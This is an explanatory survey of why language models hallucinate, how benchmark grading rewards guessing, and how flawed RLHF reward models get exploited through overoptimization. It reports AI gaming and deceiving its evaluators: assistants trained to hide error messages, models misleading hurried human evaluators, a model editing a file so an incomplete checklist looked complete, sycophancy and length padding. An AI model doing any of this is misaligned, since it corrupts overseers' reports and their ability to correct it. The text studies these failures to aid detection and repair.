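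### Facts that appear only once

Language models also state plausible falsehoods, usually called hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate for a base model, which has learned only to predict text. The minimum applies to facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, even when every training document is true. It depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. Suppose that of ten sentences giving birthdays, five are about Albert Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and two are about other people who appear once each. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%.

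Alan Turing found that the share of examples appearing exactly once in a collection, called the singleton rate, estimates how often the next example will be new. If 20% of the examples in a large collection of birthday questions appear only once, about 20% of further questions from the same source will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A model that imitates its training text will give a date anyway, because such text usually does, and a random date is wrong 364 times out of 365.

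The full result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of real text to which the model assigns a probability above a certain threshold. With s = 20%, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the minimum is 18%. With one million examples it falls to 8%, because the estimate is less certain.

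This is a forecast in the strict sense because anyone who can count the facts in the training data can calculate it before the model answers a question. But it does not prove that every chatbot must hallucinate. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors. The formula permits this because the program's δ is large. Further training can also move a model away from calibration.

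The theory does not cover myths that many documents repeat. These lie in a misleading region, because the false statement is the more likely text, whereas facts that appear once or not at all lie in an uninformative one. According to *Innovation* (2026), an earlier version of the theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala counts anything in the source documents as a fact, and the 2025 version assumes that all the training text is valid.

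### Why a guess can pay

After learning from text, a model goes through further training, often based on human preferences and partly meant to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining hallucinations to how models are graded. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". A model that is 20% sure of an answer has an expected score of 0.2 if it guesses and 0 if it answers "I don't know".

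If graders instead deduct k points for a wrong answer, a model that is right with probability p scores p − (1 − p)k points on average when it answers. If they set k = t/(1 − t), answering raises the model's expected score only when p is greater than t.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Expected score when 20% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 |
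| 3 | 75% | −2.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −7.0 |

"I don't know" scores 0 in every row. In the first row, a guess scores better on average, so the grading is misleading for makers who want the model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose that well-known tests state the confidence threshold and the penalty for a wrong answer in their instructions. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better on average when the search finds nothing.

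This argument lacks direct evidence that the grading of public tests changes how models behave. A public test affects a model only if developers train or select models to score well on it. They have an obvious reason to do so, but the paper reports no experiment that changes the grading and retrains a model. Hallucinations were also well known by 2025, so the argument explains a familiar failure rather than predicting a new one. It does imply that models would guess less if grading penalized wrong answers more heavily.

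### How often current models guess

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) built AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, to penalise wrong answers. Its "hallucination rate" is the percentage of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly, including those it declines to answer. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at their highest effort settings. *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), a report on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, gives 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for the slightly older Gemini 4 Argon.

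If two models each answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, one with a rate of 59% would get about 24 of the other 40 wrong and decline 16, while one with a rate of 4% would get about 2 wrong and decline 38.

Differences in knowledge do not explain this range. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest factual accuracy on the test but guesses on most of the questions it cannot answer. The lowest rate that Artificial Analysis lists on its evaluations page, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Guessing can also fall without a loss of knowledge. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no cost in accuracy. (That was an earlier version of the test, so the figures are not strictly comparable with November's.)

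The grading of public tests cannot by itself explain why hallucination rates differ between companies' models, since all the companies face the same tests. The companies may reward guesses differently in their own training, in which case the training signal would still be the cause. They may also use different training data or give their models different instructions. The hallucination rates do not distinguish between these explanations. They also do not contradict the bound on singletons, because it applies to base models and these models have had further training.

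The public incentive has also begun to change. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave factual accuracy 10% of the weight in its main index and avoiding hallucinations another 5%. If the index adds the weighted scores, cutting the hallucination rate from 59% to 4% would raise a model's score by 2.75 points, and only one point separated the top two models when the new index appeared. But other abilities carry much more weight, and Gemini 4 Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon overall despite guessing more often.

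To test how much the training signal matters, developers could train two copies of one base model on the same questions, with no penalty for wrong answers for the first copy and a stated penalty of 3 points for the second. If grading causes the guessing, the first copy should answer almost everything, and the second should decline whenever it is less than 75% sure.

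## Reward models and the limits of human evaluators

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, so RLHF relies on the judgements of human evaluators. The evaluators serve as the measuring instrument, as a camera or laser scanner does for a depth network, and any error they make consistently can become part of the reward.

An early example is the robot hand that learned from its reward to look as if it were grasping an object. Suppose the camera was 2 m from a ball and the hand hovered 20 cm in front of the ball. The hand would look only 11% larger than if it were holding the ball.

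If hovering and grasping look the same to evaluators, they earn the same approval, so the training signal is uninformative here and the robot learns whichever movement is easier to find. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) explains that the researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the evaluators judge depth. This supports the explanation, because the lines changed what people could see without changing the task. OpenAI observed the robot's trick but did not predict it, although anyone who knew that the evaluators had a flat picture could have.

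### From choices to scores

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between short video clips. Contractors read one or two sentences about the task, watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds, and usually chose within 3 to 5 seconds. A reward model then learned to predict their choices with this formula:

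P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the reward model's scores for the two clips. Equal scores mean a 50% chance of either choice, and a one-point lead means a 73% chance that people choose the higher-scoring clip. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win in the same way.

Training runs the formula in reverse. If people choose a over b with probability p, the loss is lowest when

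r(a) − r(b) = ln(p/(1 − p))

If evaluators pick the worse of two answers 60% of the time, the reward model scores that answer 0.41 points higher than the better one. More comparisons of the same kind make the estimate of this gap more precise but don't correct it.

Random mistakes do less damage. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since they sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. A preference that would otherwise be unanimous then appears in 95% of the answers. A reward model that did not account for these mistakes would underestimate the difference between the clips but still rank them correctly.

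The formula leads to the right scores under four assumptions:

- The evaluator sees everything that matters.
- The evaluator judges it with only random error.
- The evaluator weighed the options that the learner thinks they weighed.
- All evaluators share one standard.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when the first assumption fails. Let G(s) be the return, the total reward for everything that happened in a sequence of events s. The evaluator sees only an observation o, such as a log file, and gives each possible sequence a probability B(s|o). The return they believe in is the average

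G_obs = Σ B(s|o)·G(s)

The evaluator chooses between observations using the usual formula, with believed returns in place of true ones. A system trained on these choices learns to maximise the average believed return, J_obs, instead of the average true return, J.

The gap between the two can go either way. The overestimation error, E⁺, is the amount by which the evaluator overrates what happened, or zero if they do not overrate it. The underestimation error, E⁻, is the same for underrating. Lang and colleagues average both over everything a policy does and compare the trained policy with the truly best one:

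- **Deceptive inflation** means that the trained policy has a higher E⁺ and a higher believed return.
- **Overjustification** means that it has a lower E⁻ but also a lower true return.

Neither definition requires the system to intend anything. The paper's example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser on the details of last week's work. The adviser is better informed, but they have no time left to plan the next steps.

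Their main theorem states that if training on such feedback leads to a policy that is not truly best, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. It assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, and that the truly best policy does not also have the highest believed return. The reason is simple arithmetic. For any policy,

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

The trained policy has a higher J_obs than the best policy but a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Either its E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification.

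### Hidden errors and long logs

In the paper's first example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. It earns 1 point for the drivers and another 10 for CUDA, but loses 5 if the CUDA installation fails. It can also add a command that discards error messages. If this hides a failure, the assistant loses a further r points, because the evaluator dislikes hidden failures.

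The evaluator sees only the log. After a hidden failure, the log mentions only the drivers, exactly as if the assistant had stopped there. Let h be the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure on seeing this log. The believed return is then 1 − h(5 + r), while a failure that appears in the log returns −4. Hiding errors looks better whenever

h < 5/(5 + r)

The table applies the paper's formulas with r = 1, which gives a threshold of 83%. An evaluator who is 80% sure that a silent log means a failure was hidden therefore still rewards the assistant for hiding it.

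| Chance that CUDA installs | What the assistant does | True return | Believed return, h = 50% | Believed return, h = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Tries, and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Tries, and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Tries, and logs errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
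| 10% | Tries, and hides errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

When CUDA has a 50% chance of installing successfully, a moderately suspicious evaluator trains the assistant to hide errors, and a very suspicious one trains it to do the right thing. When the chance is only 10%, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers, but neither evaluator teaches it to. The very suspicious evaluator trains it to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding errors. No level of suspicion would teach the assistant to stop. If an attempt with hidden errors fails, it looks the same to the evaluator as stopping, and if it succeeds, it looks better.

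The second example concerns Python and NumPy, a package for numerical work. Normal logging records only errors, so a successful installation of NumPy leaves no trace. The assistant can switch on a long report, which proves the success but costs r points because the evaluator does not want to read it. Let p be the chance that the installation works and t the probability that the evaluator reads silence as success. Training makes the assistant skip NumPy altogether if

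t > (p(6 − r) − 1)/5

and makes it produce the long report if t is lower. With p = 50% and r = 1, the threshold is 30%. The best policy, a normal installation without the report, never has the highest believed return, because its successes look like doing nothing and its failures are visible.

Lang and colleagues checked both thresholds by training reward models on the choices of a simulated evaluator. The learned behaviour changed exactly where the first formula predicted, and the second formula was wrong in only four of the settings they tried. The simulated evaluator was built to follow the assumed model, so these tests confirm the mathematics but cannot show whether people form beliefs this way.

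### Correcting for what evaluators believe

A learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs could take them into account, but it still could not fully determine the reward, because some changes to the reward (the null space) leave all the evaluator's choices the same. For example, a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant discards error messages. The learner can therefore infer only an average value for the two cases, and it may wrongly conclude that discarding messages is valuable in itself. The NumPy example has no such ambiguity.

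Lang and colleagues tested this correction in four simulated settings in which ordinary training never found the best policy. The corrected version found it in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. They also proved that when no ambiguity remains, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return.

Nobody holds a probability for every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the robot is holding the ball. Each feature's value is multiplied by how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, and the sum is the evaluator's approval. If we know that an evaluator approved of the robot's hovering hand because they thought it had grasped the ball, we can attribute the approval to grasping.

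The method works only if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough. Someone who thinks every successful grasp is also gentle cannot reveal through their choices how much they value gentleness alone. It also needs a list of the features people use, which nobody has. Lang and Forré prove that a broader model can replace the exact one if it can represent every reward and pattern of feedback the exact one allows, and if the evaluator's feedback still determines the reward under it. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of large trained networks, but have not tested this.

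The approach also covers evaluators who see everything but cannot judge it. Better cameras and fuller logs would not help these evaluators. For example, a person may read every line of an attempted mathematical proof and still be wrong about whether it is correct.

### Options that the evaluator never considered

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed a cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

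Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to two theories. Under one, the flashy pack is worth a point more to the shopper, and under the other, the larger pack is. If the shopper saw both packs, one purchase of the flashy pack raises the probability of the first theory from 50% to 73%, and ten purchases raise its odds to about 22,000 to 1. If the shopper only ever saw the flashy pack, the purchases are not evidence for either theory, but a robot that wrongly assumes the shopper saw both will still grow more confident in the first theory with each purchase.

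Freedman and colleagues simulated several kinds of this mistake in small grid worlds, where a robot learned from demonstrated routes. The median harm was zero for every kind, because the robot's belief rarely changed enough to alter its behaviour. They also proved that the harm averages out to zero if the person would make the same choice from either set of options and the two sets are equally likely to be swapped. The worst cases arose when the best option was missing from the person's set and each set contained options the other lacked.

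In one simulation, the person had a plausible human habit of considering only routes that ended at the square marked as the goal, and chose the best of these, which crossed some lava. A better route avoided the lava without reaching the goal. The robot assumed that the person had rejected this route, and so learned the wrong lesson about lava.

This forecast applies less directly to chatbots, because an evaluator who compares two answers has both on the screen. The assumption still fails if the evaluator reads only the first few lines of one answer.

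### Evaluators with different standards

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what happens when a reward model's input leaves out something that affects people's choices. They call the missing information hidden context, and it can be the evaluator's identity, mood or instructions.

Their example is a chatbot that advises American school pupils on applying to college. Most users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point from reading about it and 20% gain 20 points, for an average benefit of 3.2 points per user. Comparisons record which answer a person prefers but not how much they prefer it, so an answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of them, and the reward model scores it 1.4 points below the alternative.

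The paper proves that, when there are more than two answers to rank, the reward model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule which here means ranking by the average share of comparisons each answer wins. No method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. But the ranking is correct when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, which is roughly what the usual formula assumes. Because Borda count is a voting rule, evaluators can also gain by misreporting their preferences.

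Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on a public dataset in which some evaluators were told to choose the more helpful of two answers and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each part and on both together, then gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply.

| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with people about helpfulness |
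|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious version | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious version gives each answer a range of possible scores and ranks answers by the low end of the range. An answer that is helpful but harmful gets a wide range, so it ranks poorly. The team did not have to tell the model which instructions lay behind each comparison. Researchers already knew about jailbreaks that set helpfulness against harmlessness, so the result helps explain them but did not predict them. But the theory gives developers a way to look for similar conflicts before they train a chatbot.

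### How much a small error about people can matter

Every model of human choice has small errors, so it matters whether those errors cause only small errors in the inferred reward. The main results on this question concern demonstrations, where the learner infers what people want from what they do, so these results apply to comparisons only by analogy.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that when actions can vary continuously, as with a steering wheel, a person can behave almost exactly as the learner's model of human behavior assumes and still lead the learner to infer a very wrong reward. The proof constructs a person who differs from the model only at the exact actions that appear in the data, and real people are unlikely to differ from it in that way.

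They then give a condition that rules this out, called strong log-concavity. Roughly, raising the reward for an option must never make a person turn away from it. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better shouldn't make them choose vanilla. Under this condition,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

where D measures how far the person's behaviour is from the model and c measures how strongly the condition holds. With D = 0.01 and c = 0.5, the average squared error is at most 0.04. The condition can fail even in simple navigation tasks. But in simulations of people who were short-sighted, misjudged how the world works or were still learning, small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward. The same was true for data from ten people who played a game of landing a spacecraft. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash, and the inferred reward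 improved steadily as the model of their behaviour did.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examined which errors the standard models of human behavior can tolerate. A learner that assumes people always act perfectly cannot tolerate any. One that assumes people usually choose better actions can be wrong about how noisy their choices are and still rank all policies correctly. But it must know exactly how much people discount future rewards, which is hard to find out. Skalse and Abate expected an almost correct discount rate to give an almost correct ranking.

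Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that a learner that is slightly wrong about the demonstrator's discount rate can infer a very wrong reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1. However close the assumed discount rate is to the true one, if the two differ, there are rewards for which the learner's error is about 0.5 or more, which means the inferred reward is almost unrelated to the true one.

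They also object to Hong and colleagues' measure of error, which is the squared distance between the rewards' parameters. If all the rewards in a task are tiny, reversing their signs hardly changes this distance but turns the best policy into the worst. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 changes the distance a lot but doesn't change how policies rank.

Skalse and Abate show that a small error can be disastrous for some rewards, while Hong and colleagues show that it is usually harmless for people who satisfy a certain condition. These results are compatible, and they suggest that the kind of mistake people make matters more for forecasting than its size.

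### Long answers

Reward models often give high scores to long answers whether or not they are helpful, as *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes. The paper covers this and four other stylistic biases because earlier work or its own experiments had shown that models exploit them, so length bias was discovered in existing models rather than predicted.

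No one could have predicted length bias from the preference formula alone, since a hurried evaluator might equally prefer short answers. Overjustification may be one reason for the bias. In the NumPy example, training favours a long report that the evaluator dislikes, because silence could mean that the assistant did nothing. If this also happens with chatbots, length bias should be strongest where evaluators cannot check the result directly, and weak where they can.

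A reward model's preference for longer answers is sometimes justified. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), part of the correlation between length and reward reflects real content, and the reward levels off after roughly 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). Measuring how much of the preference is an error requires pairs of answers that differ in length but contain the same information.

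### Agreement with the user

Believed return can explain sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion even when it is wrong. Suppose an evaluator is 80% sure of something false, and a correct answer is worth 1 point. An answer that agrees with them has a believed return of 0.8 and one that corrects them has 0.2, so they prefer agreement. The misleading region here is exactly the set of questions on which evaluators are confidently wrong.

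*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tested whether public reward models favor answers that agree with a user's misconception. For each prompt containing a misconception, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then compared the average scores of the two groups. The agreeing answers scored higher on a significant portion of the prompts.

To rule out errors by reward models that couldn't identify the right answer, *One Bias After Another* (2026) used only questions on which each model had scored the correct answer highest when the user offered no opinion. All five models still showed significant sycophancy once the user made a suggestion, although the four newer ones did much better than the oldest.

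Human evaluators may not be the only source of sycophancy in reward models. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the preferences of Google's language model Gemma as it followed principles that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The principles explicitly discourage sycophancy, but the fitted reward model gave it a positive weight. Gemma may have picked up the preference from human writing or from its own earlier training. The researchers could correct the weight because their reward model scores a list of named behaviours. They required that undesirable behaviours never raise the score.

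Sycophancy also tends to occur with length, as *Reward Bias Substitution* notes, so a test that does not control for length may confuse the two. Someone could have forecast sycophancy from the assumptions behind the preference formula, but, like length bias, it had already been observed before these papers measured it.

### Evaluators misled after training

There is a stronger case that the third bias was predicted. In 2017, OpenAI warned that its method was only as good as the evaluators' sense of what looks correct, and that some trained systems tricked them. Seven years later, Wen and others had people with little time or expertise evaluate the output of language models trained with RLHF. According to Lang and Forré's summary, the models led these people to overrate answers and computer programs. OpenAI had identified the condition for this failure, a task that evaluators do not understand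 well, but had not predicted how often it would happen.

Two other experiments that Lang and Forré describe used programs as evaluators. In one, by Cloud and others (2024), the evaluator could not distinguish a simulated agent reaching a diamond (good) from one reaching a ghost (bad), and the agent learned to approach the ghost. In the other, by Denison and others (2024), a language model edited a file without the evaluator detecting it, so that an incomplete checklist appeared complete. Human psychology played no part in these judgements, so a restricted view is enough to cause this kind of error.

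## What optimization does to a flawed reward

A policy trained on a reward produces the outputs that the reward model scores, so if the reward model overrates some kind of answer, training makes that kind more common. An error that affects one answer in a thousand at the start of training can affect most answers by the end. A depth network's errors don't change its training data in this way. If it predicts the wrong distance to a mirror, mirrors don't become more common in its training videos.

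### How a rare error takes over

To limit this, developers usually penalise the policy for drifting from its starting point. They measure drift by the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability/starting probability) over the trained policy's answers and is zero if nothing has changed. Training then maximises

average reward − β · KL divergence

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy under this rule is

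π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π₀(y) is the starting probability of answer y, r(y) is its reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds relative to the other answers by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1 and 7.4 when β is 0.5.

Suppose 0.1% of the starting policy's answers belong to a type that the reward model overrates by 5 points, and all other answers score 0. With β = 1, the type's weight grows from 0.001 to 0.001 × e⁵ = 0.148. The other answers keep their weight of 0.999, so the overrated type makes up 13% of the total. With β = 0.5, its weight is 0.001 × e¹⁰ = 22 and its share is 96%.

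The effect on quality is easier to see if some answers are really better. Suppose another 10% of the starting answers are worth 2 points and receive a reward of 2, while the overrated answers are worth nothing.

| β | Good answers | Overrated answers | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 23% | 1% | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 41% | 8% | 1.2 | 0.83 |
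| 0.5 | 19% | 78% | 4.3 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 5.0 | 0.00 |

Under a strong penalty, the policy improves mostly by giving more good answers, which start out a hundred times as common as the overrated ones. As the penalty weakens, the overrated answers' higher reward outweighs their rarity.

A test on typical answers may not reveal this. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a case with three possible outputs. The reward model ranks the two common ones correctly but gives its highest score to the third and worst, which has a starting probability of 2%. But that score is only 0.02 points above the best output's, so by the formula above, the worst output would become more likely than the best only if β fell below about 0.006.

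### True quality against drift

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true standard and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised against the smaller models in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed

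- d(a − c·d) for best-of-n,
- d(a − c·ln d) for reinforcement learning,

with constants a and c fitted separately for each method. Under best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = a/(2c) and is back at its starting level at d = a/c.

The team found these formulas by trying out curves rather than deriving them from a theory of the reward's errors. Still, the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. In reinforcement learning, the drift penalty did not improve the true score at any given drift. It acted like stopping training early, although the team warns that this result may depend on their settings.

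More preference data should make it safe to optimise further. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true quality that grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence. Drift beyond about ln M therefore brings no further gain and risks a loss. If the gain is exactly proportional to this expression, raising M from 600 to 300,000 supports about twice the drift and raises the best achievable gain by only 40%. Their measurements, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard, fitted the square-root curve closely. For their smallest reward model, however, a curve in plain ln M fitted almost as well.

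The safe amount of drift also varies between models and tasks. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports severe overoptimization in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, at a level of drift that did not cause it in a smaller or a larger model of the same family. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the accuracy of a model trained for legal reasoning fell from 50% to 33% on 84 test questions between steps 15 and 45, while its reward rose. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. By the end of training, the model's answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

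Optimizing a flawed reward does not always lower true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so best-of-n does no harm. In *Whether or Where?* (2026), Gui, Shao and colleagues examined 65 combinations of tasks and reward models, with 32 answers per prompt. Failures among the top-scoring answers were rare, and all occurred in code generation. However, the test could not detect failures that appear only with more than 32 answers per prompt.

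### When the penalty cannot contain the errors

How well the penalty protects against a flawed reward depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily little drift. That policy behaves like the starting policy almost all the time but very occasionally gives an enormously overrated answer.

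Suppose an answer from the starting policy scores above t with probability 1/t². A new policy that gives such answers with probability 10/t gains at least 10 points of average reward from them. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is about (10/t)·ln(10t), which is 0.09 for t = 1,000 and 0.0002 for t = 1,000,000. The average true quality hardly changes, since nearly all the answers are the same as before. If the probability of a score above t were e^(−t) instead, the same gain would require a KL divergence of about 10, however large t was.

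Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. But real errors are probably not independent of quality. In the table above, no error exceeds 5 points, yet quality still collapses because all the errors favour worthless answers. Gao and colleagues note that independent, normally distributed errors would slow the rise in true quality without reversing it, so the fall they measured must have another cause.

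Kwa and colleagues found no sign of heavy tails in two public reward models, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. They also searched for strings with extreme scores. Outputting the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average reward by only 0.03. Their theorem therefore matters mainly for future rewards, and capping the reward removes the danger it describes.

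Gui and colleagues analyse best-of-n when true quality has an upper limit and the reward's errors are independent of it. With normally distributed errors, quality keeps rising towards the limit as n grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, it levels off, and with heavy-tailed errors it eventually falls back to the starting average. A stronger correlation between reward and quality only delays the fall. If errors are larger for worse answers, even normally distributed errors can make best-of-n worse than picking at random. In one such simulation, true quality fell even though the reward ranked answers with 0.83 accuracy.

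*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n is less exposed to the most severe failures than reinforcement learning is. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the average reward from best-of-n can grow no faster than a power of ln n.

### How removing one bias can strengthen another

When developers notice that a reward favours some feature, such as length, they often subtract that feature's contribution, but this does not always help. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studies methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, found that correcting for length did not reduce overoptimization and might have worsened it.

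In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues propose that reward models favour several features that tend to occur together, so suppressing one can make a policy rely more on another. To demonstrate this, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with a public reward model and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They did four training runs at each of three values of λ.

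| Measure | No length penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open-ended questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the gap between confidence and accuracy on open-ended questions grew from 24 to 43 percentage points. Most of that increase came from lost accuracy, and only 4 points from higher stated confidence. The confidence scores also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed about where they had been before training, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the change. Multiple-choice results did not change, which makes a general loss of ability unlikely.

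Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to score unhedged answers higher. They did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change. The experiment covers only one policy and one reward model, and with four runs at λ = 8, the open-ended accuracy has a wide uncertainty range (29% to 52%).

### Why a fixed test set cannot detect the change

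Developers usually check such a repair on a fixed set of answers, for example by testing whether the reward still correlates with length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from a fixed set can distinguish a cured bias from one that has moved or been overcorrected, even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known.

The proof varies only the starting policy and holds the test set, the reward, the repair and the true quality fixed. In a simplified version, the starting policy's answers have two features, length and confidence, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is ρ. If the reward is length + confidence and β is 1, the optimal-policy formula gives each feature an average of 1 + ρ. If the repair removes length from the reward, the average length becomes ρ and the average confidence becomes 1.

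| Correlation between length and confidence | Change in length after the repair | Confidence before the repair | Confidence after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 1 |

In the second row, long answers hedge more, so the reward for length kept confidence down, and removing it doubles confidence. The fixed test gives the same result in all three rows because it never uses the starting policy's answers. Measuring length after training would not distinguish the rows either, since length falls by the same amount in each.

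Tests that check only how a reward ranks answers also can't detect changes in the reward's scale. Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but in the optimal-policy formula it has the same effect as doubling β.

The missing evidence has to come from optimised outputs. Developers can train a policy, or run best-of-n, with the reward before and after the repair, then compare the true quality and other features of the two sets of answers. The paper proves that these measurements are enough to tell the outcomes apart if the list of features is complete. Otherwise, a bias could move to an unmeasured feature. The paper recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using at least two different starting models.

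None of the 30 published repairs that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with all this evidence. For five of them, true quality fell in at least one setting, although two of these failures appeared only when the team retested the methods. The papers on another twelve reported better quality after optimisation but did not track the other features. The papers on the remaining thirteen did not measure the change in quality after optimisation.

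One of the repairs they retested had reduced the average correlation between reward and length, across all prompts together, from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, and within a prompt the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the repair. Three of them did so more strongly than they had favoured longer answers before it.

### Predicting which flaw a policy exploits

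Knowing all of a reward's flaws may not be enough to predict which one will matter. Suppose flaw A appears in 1% of the starting answers and is overrated by 3 points, while flaw B appears in 0.01% and is overrated by 6. Under the optimal-policy formula, A ends up five times as common as B when β is 1, but B ends up four times as common as A when β is 0.5. A different starting policy, or an earlier repair that removed one of the flaws, could reverse either result.

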